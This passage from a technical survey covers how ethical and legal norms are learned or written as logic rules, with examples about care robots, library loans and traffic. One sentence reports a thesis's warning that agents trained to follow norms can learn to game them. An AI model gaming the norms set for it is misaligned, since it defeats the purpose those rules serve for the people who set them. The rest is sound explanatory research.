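These scores were much higher than those of two modified versions of ILED, one of which discards a whole batch of examples if any conflict with the existing rules, while the other stops learning after a set number of conflicts. But ICILP/R* lost more than a quarter of its test score as the share of wrong labels rose from about 0.1% to about 1%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since the test set had only about 100 examples. Still, it suggests that the method may perform poorly on ethical labels, on which people are likely to disagree far more often.

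On the full CAVIAR data, the task was to learn when two people start and stop meeting. ICILP/R* scored 0.85, behind FastLAS but ahead of ILASP3 and OLED, an online relative of ILED. This ranking is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier papers and excluded their own results on test sets with labels they considered impossible. On five tasks that required grouping the words of a sentence into phrases, ICILP/R* averaged 0.748 and INSPIRE averaged 0.733, though INSPIRE did better on one of the five.

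Wang and colleagues found that their learner handled contradictory labels better than the two versions of ILED on one set of video data. This result doesn't support their broader conclusion that the framework can learn ethical rules and "guarantee" explainability and robustness. They acknowledge that the system's memory grows with every new kind of case and that translating ordinary language into logic needs more work. Because ethical standards differ between regions, they suggest a separate rule base for each.

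### A return to hand-written rules

Much of the recent work by Dyoub and Lisi relies on rules that experts write. In *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, they turned to fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic suits open texture in one respect, because a borderline case can belong partly to a category.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, applied fuzzy rules to the MedEthEx dilemma, with a care robot in place of the health worker. The robot rates the severity of the patient's condition and the patient's mental state from 0 to 10. The rules convert these ratings into a risk level, and then into a decision to accept the patient's refusal, try again later or try again now. The design allows rules to be learned from data, but experts wrote all the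 rules in the version Dyoub and Lisi built.

The change affects the verdicts. A patient with a severe condition and a good mental state counts as medium risk, so the robot tries again later. MedEthEx would accept the patient's refusal if it was fully autonomous, but the fuzzy rules have no separate input for autonomy.

Dyoub and Lisi checked these rules more formally than the earlier learned ones. They compared the rules with a reference model based on experts' views and found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After they added this factor, the rules passed one numerical test but failed another, scoring 0.64 where the experts required more than 0.7.

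Two further papers extend the fuzzy approach. *ff4ERA* (2025) presents a way to calculate ethical risk scores, which designers can adjust by recalibrating the expert judgments behind them. In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) link each rule to principles such as autonomy, so that the program can report how much each principle contributed to a decision. They also replace the single reference model with several, one for each group of stakeholders. The rules pass if, for every input, they agree closely enough with at least one group's model. This standard is lenient because a robot's rules could match the hospital's model in one case and the patient's in the next and still pass.

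Researchers still pursue the idea of learning from cases. In *Towards Practical Ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) propose a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience and illustrate it with a couple of medical case studies.

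## How are obligations with deadlines learned from records of behaviour?

To learn an obligation with a deadline, a program needs a way to represent how the obligation starts, continues and ends. An expert can judge a sales claim on its own, but needs a record covering several days to see that a book is overdue, because the breach is a failure to return it.

### An obligation as a fluent

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for reasoning about events and their effects over time. Events start and end fluents, and a fluent persists until something ends it. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2014), in *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, use a simple version with two general rules:

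```
holdsAt(F, T+1) :- initiatedAt(F, T).
holdsAt(F, T+1) :- holdsAt(F, T), not terminatedAt(F, T).
```

Under the first rule, a fluent that starts at one time point holds at the next. Under the second, a fluent that holds now still holds at the next time point unless something ends it now. Because of the `not`, nobody has to list everything that stays the same.

Suppose the library requires members to return a book within three days. Each time point is a day, and `must_return(P, B, D)` means that P must return B by day D:

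```
initiatedAt(must_return(P, B, T+3), T) :-
    happensAt(borrows(P, B), T).

terminatedAt(must_return(P, B, D), T) :-
    happensAt(returns(P, B), T), holdsAt(must_return(P, B, D), T).

violation(P, B, D+1) :- holdsAt(must_return(P, B, D), D+1).
```

The loan starts the obligation and the return ends it. If the obligation still holds on the day after the deadline, there is a violation. Say Ana borrows *Emma* on day 0 and must return it by day 3. If she returns it on day 3, the obligation no longer holds on day 4 and there is no violation. If she returns it on day 5, the obligation still holds on day 4, which is a violation. Missing the deadline does not end the obligation, so she still has to return the book. The deadline here is a date, whereas in the institutions that Corapi and colleagues build it is an event.

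This encoding can wrongly show a borrower as overdue, a flaw that a designer could easily miss. The obligation starts the day after borrowing, so if Ana returns a book on the day she borrows it, her return does not end the obligation. Recording hours instead of days would avoid most such cases.

### Finding the number of days

Now suppose the library has forgotten how long the loan period was. The learner may propose the first rule with any whole number in place of 3. It has records of three loans, all made on day 0:

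| Book returned on | Label | Limits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| day 2 | compliant | 2 days or more |
| day 3 | compliant | 3 days or more |
| day 5 | violation | 4 days or fewer |

Limits of 3 and 4 days both fit all the labels. The two rules are equally long, so preferring shorter rules does not help choose between them. A book returned on day 4 would show which limit is right, because it is late under the 3-day limit and on time under the 4-day limit. More returns on day 1 or day 6 would not help, because both limits classify them the same way.

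The date of the violation would also identify the limit. The last book in the table becomes overdue on day 4 if the limit is 3 days and on day 5 if it is 4 days, so that single late return would be enough if the library had recorded when the fine began.

If no loan is ever labelled a violation, every limit of three days or more fits the records. Having no obligation also fits, and the learner would choose that because it takes no rules. Rewriting the norm as a permission to keep the book doesn't help, since the shortest rule that permits the compliant loans lets members keep every book forever. Although compliant loans can rule out limits shorter than three days, they can't establish that a limit exists. To learn a limit from such records, the designer would have to add an assumption, such as that the rule is as strict as the records allow.

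### Working back from effects to causes

The learner has to find rules for `initiatedAt` and `terminatedAt`, but records often show only the times when a fluent held. This is another case of non-observational learning, so the learner uses abduction to supply the missing facts.

Katzouris and colleagues give an example in the style of CAVIAR, the collection of annotated video. One pair of people is fighting at time 1 but not at time 2, so their fight must have ended at time 1. Another pair is not fighting at time 2 but is at time 3, so that fight must have started at time 2. From these two facts and the rest of the record, XHAIL learns:

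```
initiatedAt(fighting(X, Y), T) :- holdsAt(close(X, Y, 23), T).
terminatedAt(fighting(X, Y), T) :- happensAt(walking(Y), T).
```

The number 23 is a distance in pixels. Under these rules, any two people who stand close together start to fight. Both people in the second pair had also moved abruptly at time 2, but XHAIL dropped those conditions because the rule fitted without them. The fuller definition from Katzouris and colleagues requires one person to be active or to move abruptly while the other is not inactive. An obligation is also a fluent, so a learner could make the same kind of mistake about when an obligation begins.

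### Long streams of events

XHAIL considers all the examples at once, which becomes very slow on long records. Katzouris and colleagues therefore built ILED, the incremental learner that later revised the rules about sales claims. ILED divides the record into windows. Each window covers at least two consecutive time points, because an event's effect appears one time point after the event.

When a new window contradicts the current rules, ILED narrows a rule or adds one, as it did with the sales claims. It needs to check only added rules against the earlier windows, and it narrows them where necessary. It never deletes a rule or a condition, since this could force it to search the earlier windows repeatedly. Each revision therefore takes at most one pass through them.

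Katzouris and colleagues compared the two systems on 1,000 time points of CAVIAR data, selected to be free of labelling errors. They also generated about 100,000 time points of synthetic data, using hand-written rules to label random streams of events. On the synthetic data, each system trained on 1,000 time points and was tested on the rest. In the table, precision is the share of a system's detections that were right, and recall is the share of true cases it found. ILED used windows of 50 time points.

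| Data | Learner | Training time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | ILED | 23 seconds | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Real | XHAIL | 26 minutes | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Synthetic | ILED | 34 seconds | 57.6% | 71.8% |
| Synthetic | XHAIL | 6 hours | 63.8% | 71.9% |

ILED was far faster than XHAIL and lost little accuracy, although its rule sets were about 17% larger. With windows of 100 time points, its precision on the synthetic data rose to 63.2%, close to XHAIL's, but training took almost eight minutes. Both systems had low precision on this data, so neither fully recovered the rules that produced the labels, even though the labels contained no mistakes.

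ILED cannot connect two events that fall in different windows, which is a problem for learning deadlines. If the library lends books for three weeks and each window covers ten days, the loan and the violation never appear in the same window. The designer could use longer windows, which take more time to process, or record each day which obligations are in force and when they fall due.

In 2016, Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras published OLED, which drops ILED's requirement that the rules fit every label. OLED reads the stream once and uses a statistical bound, the Hoeffding bound, to determine when it has processed enough examples to choose one version of a rule over another.

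### Revising a norm from good and bad outcomes

In the library example, each label records whether a member broke the norm, but in other cases an authority may know only whether the outcome was good. A road operator might want low emissions and short journeys. It cannot order drivers to have short journeys, so it has to regulate something they control, such as speed.

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) starts from an existing norm and a set of traces labelled good or bad. The program receives only the labels, with no explanation of what made a trace good, whereas the designer's use cases for the file-sharing institution described outcomes in the same vocabulary as the rules. The method, called DDNR, is a statistical search outside ILP, but its norms are still readable rules.

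Each norm has a condition that brings it into force, a prohibited state and a deadline that ends it. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. DDNR can change any of these parts:

| Part | Change that weakens the norm | Change that makes it stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: any vehicle entering kilometre 2 | only trucks | start at kilometre 1 |
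| Prohibited state: over 70 km/h | over 80 km/h | over 60 km/h |
| Deadline: kilometre 7 | kilometre 6 | kilometre 8 |

An alteration may combine changes in both directions. DDNR takes the new conditions from states that occur in the traces, then chooses the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces that are either bad and violate the norm or not bad and don't violate it. *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems* (Dell'Anna, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method that also lists changes for obligations. A later deadline makes a prohibition stricter by keeping it in force for longer, but it makes an obligation, such as returning a book, easier to meet.

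Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on prohibitions in a traffic simulator. They ran 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre highway, each with 1,500 cars and trucks and one randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. These were the average accuracies:

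| Test | Original norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 54% | 56% |
| Strengthening | 54% | 75% |
| Alteration | 54% | 78% |
| Alteration, on withheld journeys from the same simulations | 53% | 78% |
| Alteration, on new journeys with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

The gain from alteration varied widely between simulations. The median was 10 percentage points and the largest was 88, but in at least a quarter of the simulations there was no gain. Since few drivers broke the original norms, a gain of 88 points is possible only where most journeys were bad, and there a norm that forbids most journeys scores well.

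The fall from 78% to 59% on new journeys is the more serious problem. Drivers behave differently under different norms, so a norm that fits journeys made under the old speed limit may fit poorly once that limit no longer applies. The experiments also measured only how well the norms sorted recorded journeys, not whether enforcing the revised norms would reduce emissions or travel times.

When everyone obeys a norm, the data don't show whether breaking it would lead to better outcomes. Suppose a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam. Every journey is bad, but every driver complies, so the data contain no violations. DDNR can then only make the norm stricter, although the operator needs to relax it. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under several norms, including periods with no norm in force.

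### Why an exact answer is hard to find

DDNR computes an approximate answer because finding an exact one can take too long. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any norm of this form sorts all the traces correctly. A computer can therefore check a proposed norm quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The result covers both prohibitions and obligations.

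The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a set of traces. The puzzle has statements that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names three options, such as "x is true" or "y is false", at least one of which must hold.

In the version for obligations, the traces force one state, s, to start the obligation and another, t, to be its deadline. Each statement also gets two states, u for "true" and v for "false", and the learner must decide which of them fulfil the obligation. The labels limit its choice:

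- The trace s, v, u, t is compliant, so at least one of u and v must fulfil the obligation.
- The trace s, v, t, s, u, t is a violation, so u and v cannot both fulfil it.
- For each clause, a compliant trace has the clause's three options between s and t, so at least one of them must fulfil it.

Any norm that fits all the traces can therefore be converted into a solution to the puzzle, and vice versa. A fast method for learning such norms would also solve the puzzle fast, which nobody knows how to do. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that finding a smallest revision of an existing norm is NP-complete too, and Dell'Anna shows the same for weakening one.

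For some sets of traces, no norm of this form separates the compliant traces from the violating ones. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a compliant trace s1, s2, s3 and a violating trace s1, s1, s2, s3. The traces differ only in how long the first state lasts, and norms of this form cannot depend on that. The library would have the same problem if its records looked the same for every day the book was on loan. No such norm could then separate a return on day 3 from one on day 5, unless each state included the age of the loan. In the highway example, each state includes the vehicle's position, so the deadline is a place on the road.

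### Learning from people who obey the rules

Records of skilled or law-abiding behaviour are often easier to collect than labelled violations. *Inverse reinforcement learning through logic constraint inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) combines ILP with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. If a driver who wants to arrive quickly stops at an empty crossing, the stop suggests that a rule forbids driving on. ILP can then turn many such observations into general constraints. Baert and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and in a traffic simulator.

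This can compensate for the lack of violations, but it depends on identifying people's goals correctly. If some drivers take the coast road for the view, a program that assumes they want the fastest route may infer that they are forbidden to use the direct road.

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) fills the gap with a written rule instead. Modal logic evaluates a statement across several possible situations, and Sulc's model learns a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which each next situation is permitted. In the introductory example, a car waiting at a red light can keep waiting (1), drive off once the light is green (0.9) or drive through on red (0.6). The written rule is that in every permitted next situation, a car facing a red light does not move.

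The model scores each next situation by subtracting its permission from 1 and adding 1 if the situation obeys the rule. The lowest score, capped at 1, is the degree to which the rule holds. Driving through on red has a permission of 0.6 and breaks the rule, so it scores 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, and the rule holds only to degree 0.4. Training raises this degree towards 1 by lowering the permission to drive through on red. Driving off on green obeys the rule, so its permission can stay high.

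The traffic study uses the same approach to learn permitted movements from compliant driving and one written rule. The rule determines what is permitted in situations missing from the demonstrations, and has the same role as a labelled violation in the library example. The method produces a table of permissions that people can inspect entry by entry, whereas ILP would produce a general rule. Sulc describes the case studies as illustrations, not benchmarks, and reports that an established, simpler method does at least as well on most of the tasks.

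A person also supplies the norms in Alcaraz (2026), *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. This thesis presents a pipeline in which an agent learns by trial and error while artificial advisers argue about which norms apply. The pipeline learns from data which reasons make a norm inapplicable and which bring it back into force. In the library, it might learn that the three-day limit does not apply when the building is closed, unless the returns box is open, but somebody would still have to write down the limit itself. Alcaraz also warns that agents trained to follow norms can learn to game them, which the thesis calls norm avoidance.

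## What decides which rule is found when many fit?

Suppose a care robot has to learn when to notify a doctor, and a nurse has given it two verdicts. Ben refused his medicine, faces serious harm without it and is not competent to decide for himself, so the robot must notify the doctor. Ruth refused hers, faces little harm and is competent, so the robot must not. Two rules fit:

```
notify(P) :- patient(P), high_harm(P).
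notify(P) :- patient(P), not competent(P).
```

Each rule has one condition besides `patient(P)`, which only gives the type, so a preference for short rules does not help choose between them. They give different results when a competent patient refuses medicine and faces serious harm. The robot notifies the doctor under the harm rule but not under the competence rule.

The evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about other cases, which philosophers call underdetermination. Refusal, serious harm and competence are yes-or-no properties, so they give eight kinds of patient. The nurse's verdicts cover two of these. A policy could give either verdict on each of the other six, so 64 policies fit hers. The result depends on choices that people made before the learner received any verdicts, starting with the vocabulary, so a faster solver would not help to choose between the policies.

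### A new word can make a rule shorter

A third rule also fits both verdicts:

```
notify(P) :- patient(P), refused(P), high_harm(P).
```

It has two conditions, so a learner that minimises length never returns it. Now suppose someone adds a definition to the background knowledge:

```
emergency(P) :- refused(P), high_harm(P).
```

The longer rule becomes `notify(P) :- patient(P), emergency(P)`, which has one condition and ties with the other two. The patients and the verdicts are the same as before. The new candidate matters for patients who are seriously ill but take their medicine:

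| Patient | Harm rule | Competence rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, refuses, serious harm | notify | do not notify | notify |
| Not competent, refuses, little harm | do not notify | notify | do not notify |
| Competent, takes the medicine, serious harm | notify | do not notify | do not notify |

The length of a rule therefore depends on which concepts already have names, and whoever writes the background knowledge chooses those names.

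Vocabulary also determines whether the search can finish. In *Exploring ILASP Through Logic Puzzles Modelling*, Dreossi used ILASP to learn the rules of Star Battle, a puzzle in which the player places stars on a grid so that each row, column and marked field has exactly one, and no two stars touch. With separate predicates for "same row", "same column", "same field" and "neighbour", the mode declarations generated more than 56,000 candidate rules and ILASP ran out of memory. Dreossi then defined `incompatible`, which holds between two cells if they are related in any of these four ways. The new declarations generated 526 candidates, and ILASP learned a single constraint that forbids stars in two incompatible cells.

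That definition made the ban learnable but merged four bans into one. If a variant of the puzzle allowed stars to touch, the learner could not relax only the ban on touching unless someone gave it the separate predicates again.

### Is a shorter norm a better one?

Cropper and Dumančić call the preference for the smallest program an Occamist bias, after Occam's razor. The usual justification is that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is the most likely to be true. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) separate two claims made under this name. One, which they describe as widely accepted, is that if two rules predict new cases equally well, the simpler one is preferable. The other, which they consider generally incorrect, is that if two rules fit the training cases equally well, the simpler one will predict new cases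 better.

One study tested the preference for short rules by extending Popper, an ILP system that finds a provably best hypothesis, to work with seven different measures of "best". It compared them on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, chess and image descriptions. No measure was consistently best. Minimising errors on the training data did well overall, as did minimising those errors plus program length. Adding a preference for smaller programs improved predictions on some tasks and worsened them on others. None of the domains involved ethics or law, so the results don't show how often short norms are right, but they do mean that we can't assume a norm is right just because it is short.

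The measure that adds errors to length works poorly when there are few positive examples, as in the robot's case and often in ethical training sets. A rule with a head and one condition has length 2, so it scores at least 2. Returning no rule scores only 1, for the unexplained verdict on Ben. The best hypothesis by this measure is therefore that the robot never has to notify anyone.

Some evidence favours short rules in access control. D'Asaro repeated an experiment in which FastLAS learns an access policy from granted and refused requests. When the policy had to fit every request, FastLAS returned about 55 rules, some of which admitted a single named user. When it could leave requests unexplained for a penalty of one point each, it returned about nine, including one that lets managers handle budgets. The average F1 score on unseen requests rose from 0.929 to 0.974.

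All of that gain came from fewer wrongful refusals. Recall rose from 0.905 to 1.000, while precision fell from 0.954 to 0.950, so about one in twenty requests that the short policy granted should have been refused. A company might prefer the longer policy for requests concerning confidential files.

A learner that prefers short norms leaves out every condition that the cases don't require, which is the main objection to this preference. Many conditions in real norms, such as a requirement to obtain consent or an exemption for someone acting under threat, protect people in uncommon situations, which are the least likely to appear in a small training set. If none appear, the learner omits the protection even though no case has shown that it is unnecessary.

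FastLAS lets the designer rank rules by a measure other than length. D'Asaro gives a log of two requests, one granted to a manager with high clearance and one refused to a staff member with low clearance. "Accept managers" and "accept people with high clearance" fit the log equally well and are equally short. FastLAS returned the rule about managers. After D'Asaro added one line that gave conditions about a person's role an extra penalty point, it returned the rule about clearance. A designer could favour the competence rule for the care robot in the same way, by giving conditions about harm an extra penalty. This also puts the value judgement in writing, where other people can dispute it.

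### Few edits, broad rules and narrow rules

When a rulebook already exists, a learner can prefer the revision with the fewest edits. This makes sense for norms because people have planned around the existing rules and somebody with authority may have approved them. But the number of edits is a poor guide to how much a revision affects people, as shown by the file-sharing revision that fitted its use case but was wrong. It is an even worse guide when the revision changes a definition. Suppose a hospital uses `emergency` in twenty rules. Adding `not competent(P)` to the definition of `emergency` changes all twenty, but it counts as one edit, the same as adding it only to the rule for notifying a doctor.

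Another option is to prefer the most general policy that fits, or the most specific. Under the most general policy, the robot notifies the doctor about seven of the eight kinds of patient, all except Ruth's. Under the most specific, it notifies the doctor only about patients like Ben. The other 62 policies fall between these two in generality.

Anderson and Anderson chose a general principle for GenEth because they wanted it to give provisional answers in untested cases. A more specific rule covers only the cases that have already been judged. That makes it attractive when the rule authorises something dangerous, but less so for a duty to help, since a robot that stays silent about every unfamiliar patient can also do harm.

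Whether a general rule is strict or lenient depends on its head. Removing a condition makes a rule apply to more cases, so a preference for short rules tends to produce broad permissions when the head is `permitted` and broad bans when it is `forbidden`. A designer who picks the head for convenience may therefore also decide how strict the policy is.

### What happens to cases that no rule covers?

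D'Asaro's access task has templates only for `accept`, so the system refuses any request that no rule accepts. If a contractor, a role absent from the log, asks for access, the system refuses under the rule "accept managers". But the designer could have asked the learner for rules about `deny` and let everything else through. The rule "deny staff" fits the same two requests and is just as short, but it lets the contractor in.

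Refusing by default suits a store of medical records, because a person wrongly refused can ask again but nobody can undo a leak. Permitting by default suits a public park, where visitors would otherwise need a rule for every harmless activity. In both cases the choice depends on which mistake is worse, and someone has to give the learner that information.

A designer can avoid a single default by learning rules for both `accept` and `deny`, and asking a person to decide requests that match neither. This needs enough labelled cases of both kinds. It also needs a person who can answer in time, and the care robot may not have one.

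Because of negation as failure, the two rules that fitted the nurse's verdicts also give opposite results when a patient's file is incomplete. The robot notifies the doctor under the competence rule if nobody has recorded whether the patient is competent, but does not notify the doctor under the harm rule if the level of harm is missing.

### Testing GenEth's driving principle on a new pair

Anderson and Anderson published the bounds for their driving principle, so one can calculate what it does in a case outside its training set. In one such case, action A is better than action B by 1 at keeping the car in its lane but worse by 4 at preventing harm to people, the largest difference that scale allows. The two actions are equal on the other three duties.

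| Comparison | Lane | Harm prevention | Disjunct satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A preferable to B? | 1 | −4 | `lane >= 1` |
| Is B preferable to A? | −1 | 4 | `harm_prevention >= 1` |

Under the principle, action A is preferable to action B, and B is preferable to A. Anderson and Anderson interpret such a result as equal preference, so a car using the principle could choose slightly better lane-keeping over preventing the most serious harm it can represent.

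The six training cases did not require this result. Suppose the first disjunct were:

```
lane >= 1 and harm_prevention >= -1
```

Only one training case needs this disjunct: case 2, in which the driver weaves in and out of the lane. That case has a harm differential of 0, so the stricter principle also fits all six verdicts, but it ranks B higher. The weights 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, which fit the same cases, also rank B higher, by six points. No negative example required the extra bound, so GenEth did not add it.

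An ethicist could enter the new pair as a seventh case, with B as the better action. GenEth would then have to change the first disjunct, but could do so by raising the lane bound to 2. This bound still covers Case 2, and the principle would still produce a tie whenever an action was better by 2 on lane-keeping and worse by 4 on preventing harm.

The ties can also prevent the principle from sorting actions into groups of equal preference, as Anderson and Anderson intend it to do. For example, three actions might score 1, 0 and −1 on lane-keeping and be otherwise the same. Under the published bounds, the action scoring 0 ties with each of the other two, but the principle strictly prefers the action scoring 1 to the one scoring −1. The three actions therefore cannot all belong to one group, and any split would separate two actions that tie.

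### What the examples can and cannot teach

Dreossi was mainly interested in how the choice of examples changes what ILASP learns. For the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, one positive and one negative example for each constraint were enough. ILASP learned everything needed for the puzzle from six examples and six candidate rules.

The results were worse when the examples did not target particular rules. For a sliding-tile puzzle, Dreossi replaced some of the purpose-built examples with complete solutions generated by another program, and ILASP learned no new rules from them. A positive example only has to match one answer set, so a program that allows too much still accepts every correct solution. The library's records of compliant loans had the same limitation.

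A learner can find a ban and miss an obligation, as ILASP did on Star Battle. It learned that incompatible cells must not both contain stars and that a cell may or may not contain one. It did not learn that every field must have a star, so its rules accept a board with too few. The candidate rules included one requiring exactly one star in each field, but ILASP selected the rule that made stars optional because it was shorter. It learned the requirement only after Dreossi removed the template that produced the shorter rule.

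The form of the negative examples helps explain this. Each one listed atoms that must not occur together, and such a list cannot describe a missing star. Similarly, a list of things care workers did wrong will not teach a robot that it must check on patients. Teaching it this duty requires an example of an omission, which in ILASP means naming an atom whose absence is the fault.

### When the vocabulary lacks the relevant concept

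Leaving out a relevant predicate can make a task unsolvable, as the library's templates showed, but the omission can also go unnoticed. Suppose the nurse decides by competence and the robot has no predicate for it. If the vocabulary includes something correlated with competence, such as the ward where a patient sleeps, the learner may return a rule about wards and report success.

In predicate invention, the learner tries to fill such gaps automatically by creating a new predicate, defining it and using it in its rules. Older systems gave these predicates names such as `inv_1`, which people had to decipher. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose predicates with meaningful names, then ran each definition on examples in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that the models could correct it. Aleph, an established ILP system, learned the final rules.

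Their tasks were nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models could not rely on knowing poker. A pair requires two different cards of the same rank. Aleph had no predicate for "different", and without one, a condition asking for two cards of the same rank is true of every hand, because both variables can refer to the same card. A language model supplied the missing piece (`\=` means "is not equal to"):

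```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :- exist_card(H, C1), exist_card(H, C2),
    C1 \= C2, rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).

one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

When Yu and colleagues gave each card a fixed position instead, Aleph learned the concept without the invention but needed ten rules, one for each pair of positions. Norms can also require two things to be different. If a payment requires two signatures and the vocabulary cannot express that the signers are different people, the learned rule will let one person sign twice.

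Without fixed positions, the success rates were as follows. Each percentage is an average over seven language models, with 45 trials each:

| Method | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
| With invented predicates, unchecked | 58% |
| With predicates that the language model checked itself | 73% |
| With predicates checked in Prolog | 80% |
| Checked in Prolog, without reusing earlier inventions | 67% |

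Part of the gap between 0 and 58% comes from the starting vocabulary, since a person could also have supplied a predicate for "different". The rule for a pair also wrongly accepts three of a kind, which contains two cards of the same rank. No negative example contradicts the rule, because the negative examples for each concept came only from lower-ranked hands. A mistake like this can be harder to notice when a well-named predicate makes the rule read naturally.

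An invented predicate can only combine facts already in the data. The new predicate for pairs, for example, combines the ranks of the cards. If nobody has assessed a patient's competence, a definition built from the existing records can at best approximate it.

### Language models that draft the vocabulary or the rules

Sometimes the missing facts are in written descriptions that nobody has translated into logic. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) uses one language model to draft the predicates, types and mode declarations from sample texts, and another to criticise the draft. A third model translates the texts into facts, and an ILP system that tolerates some wrong labels learns the rules.

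They tested this on two invented tasks. One was to decide whether shoes suit a business occasion, and the other was Zendo, a game in which players infer a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. They compared the pipeline with two methods in which language models produce the hypotheses themselves, as text or code. The ranges cover the different language models they tried:

| Method | Shoes | Zendo | Average |
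|---|---|---|---|
| Language models draft the vocabulary, ILP learns the rules | 88% | 77–81% | 82–85% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95–98% | 47–60% | 71–79% |
| HypoGeniC | 52–83% | 47–73% | 63–72% |

The ILP pipeline was clearly better on Zendo, which involves relations between pieces, but Iterative Hypothesis Refinement was better on the shoes. Each test set had only about 20 items, though Yang and colleagues averaged three runs. They also generated the descriptions from templates that stated every relevant property explicitly. Real records, such as a nurse's notes, may never mention the consideration that decided a case.

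Language models can also propose the rules. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the background knowledge, examples and mode declarations for 30 standard ILP tasks. Prolog tested each proposal and reported any errors to the model. All three models solved every task, as did Popper. The models needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average and Popper needed 6.8, but Popper was at least four times faster in total, averaging 82 seconds per task.

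On tasks of this size, choosing among the rules that fit now matters more than finding one. One task was to learn a rule for which memory locations a program's variables can refer to, and it had no negative examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the textbook solution, although the examples could not distinguish it from rules that were too broad. GPT 5.4 Pro also found a correct rule, but in a later step that asked for shorter versions, it simplified the rule into a wrong one that still passed every test.

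Gemini's success suggests that a language model can supply knowledge missing from the examples. A model that recognises `refused` and `competent` may propose the usual rule of medical ethics, which is useful if the hospital follows that rule but wrong if it has deliberately adopted another. The two verdicts about Ben and Ruth would not show which rule the hospital follows.

The models also used predicates that had not been declared. In one Zendo task, the solution used inequality, which the mode declarations did not include, and Prolog accepted it because it gave the right answers. This was harmless in a game, but a hospital might deliberately leave patients' nationality out of the declarations while the background knowledge still contains it. The hospital would then need a separate check that rejects any rule using an undeclared predicate.

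Benterki and colleagues repeated all 30 tasks after replacing the predicate names with meaningless ones such as `p1`. The models still solved every task but needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds. Some solutions also changed. The Zendo solution grew from two rules to seven, and one for a game's scoring grew from 8 literals to 18. A designer of norms could run the same check by learning rules once with the real names and once with neutral ones. If the two sets of rules give different results on new cases, the training cases are not enough to determine how those cases should be decided.

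## Which cases should a teacher supply?

The nurse's two verdicts were not enough to determine the care robot's rule because Ben and Ruth differ in both harm and competence. A single patient who differed from Ben only in being competent would help, even though a hundred more like each of them would not.

Such a patient is a near miss, a case that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect and gets the opposite verdict. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) traces the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on teaching a program to recognise arches made of toy blocks. An arch has two pillars with a gap between them and a roof on top. A tower of blocks is not an arch, but it differs from one in too many ways to teach much. Two touching pillars with a roof are a near miss, which shows that an arch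 needs the gap. Winston still taught the example in his 2010 lecture *Learning*.

### Three conditions and four cases

Suppose the hospital's policy is to notify the doctor only if a patient has refused the medicine, faces serious harm without it and is not competent. The robot doesn't know this. Ben and three near misses are enough to teach it:

| Refused? | Serious harm? | Competent? | Verdict | What the verdict shows |
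|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | notify (Ben) | these properties together are enough |
| no | yes | no | do not notify | the refusal is necessary |
| yes | no | no | do not notify | the serious harm is necessary |
| yes | yes | yes | do not notify | the lack of competence is necessary |

If the policy is a single rule, it can require each property, require its opposite or ignore it, which makes 27 possible rules. Ben's verdict leaves eight of them. Each near miss then halves the number, to four, two and finally one. Ruth's verdict would have removed only two of the eight. No shorter rule fits the four cases, so a learner that prefers short rules has to keep all three conditions:

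```
notify(P) :- patient(P), refused(P), high_harm(P), not competent(P).
```

If the eight kinds of patient were equally common, the robot would need to see about 17 random patients, on average, to meet all four of these kinds. It would probably need more on a real ward, where most patients take their medicine.

The four cases determine the policy only if it is a single rule. The hospital might also want the doctor notified when a patient would come to little harm without a medicine they are taking, so that the doctor can consider stopping it. These patients differ from Ben in at least two respects, so no near miss to Ben would reveal this second rule. The teacher needs a separate positive case, with its own near misses, for each reason to notify the doctor.

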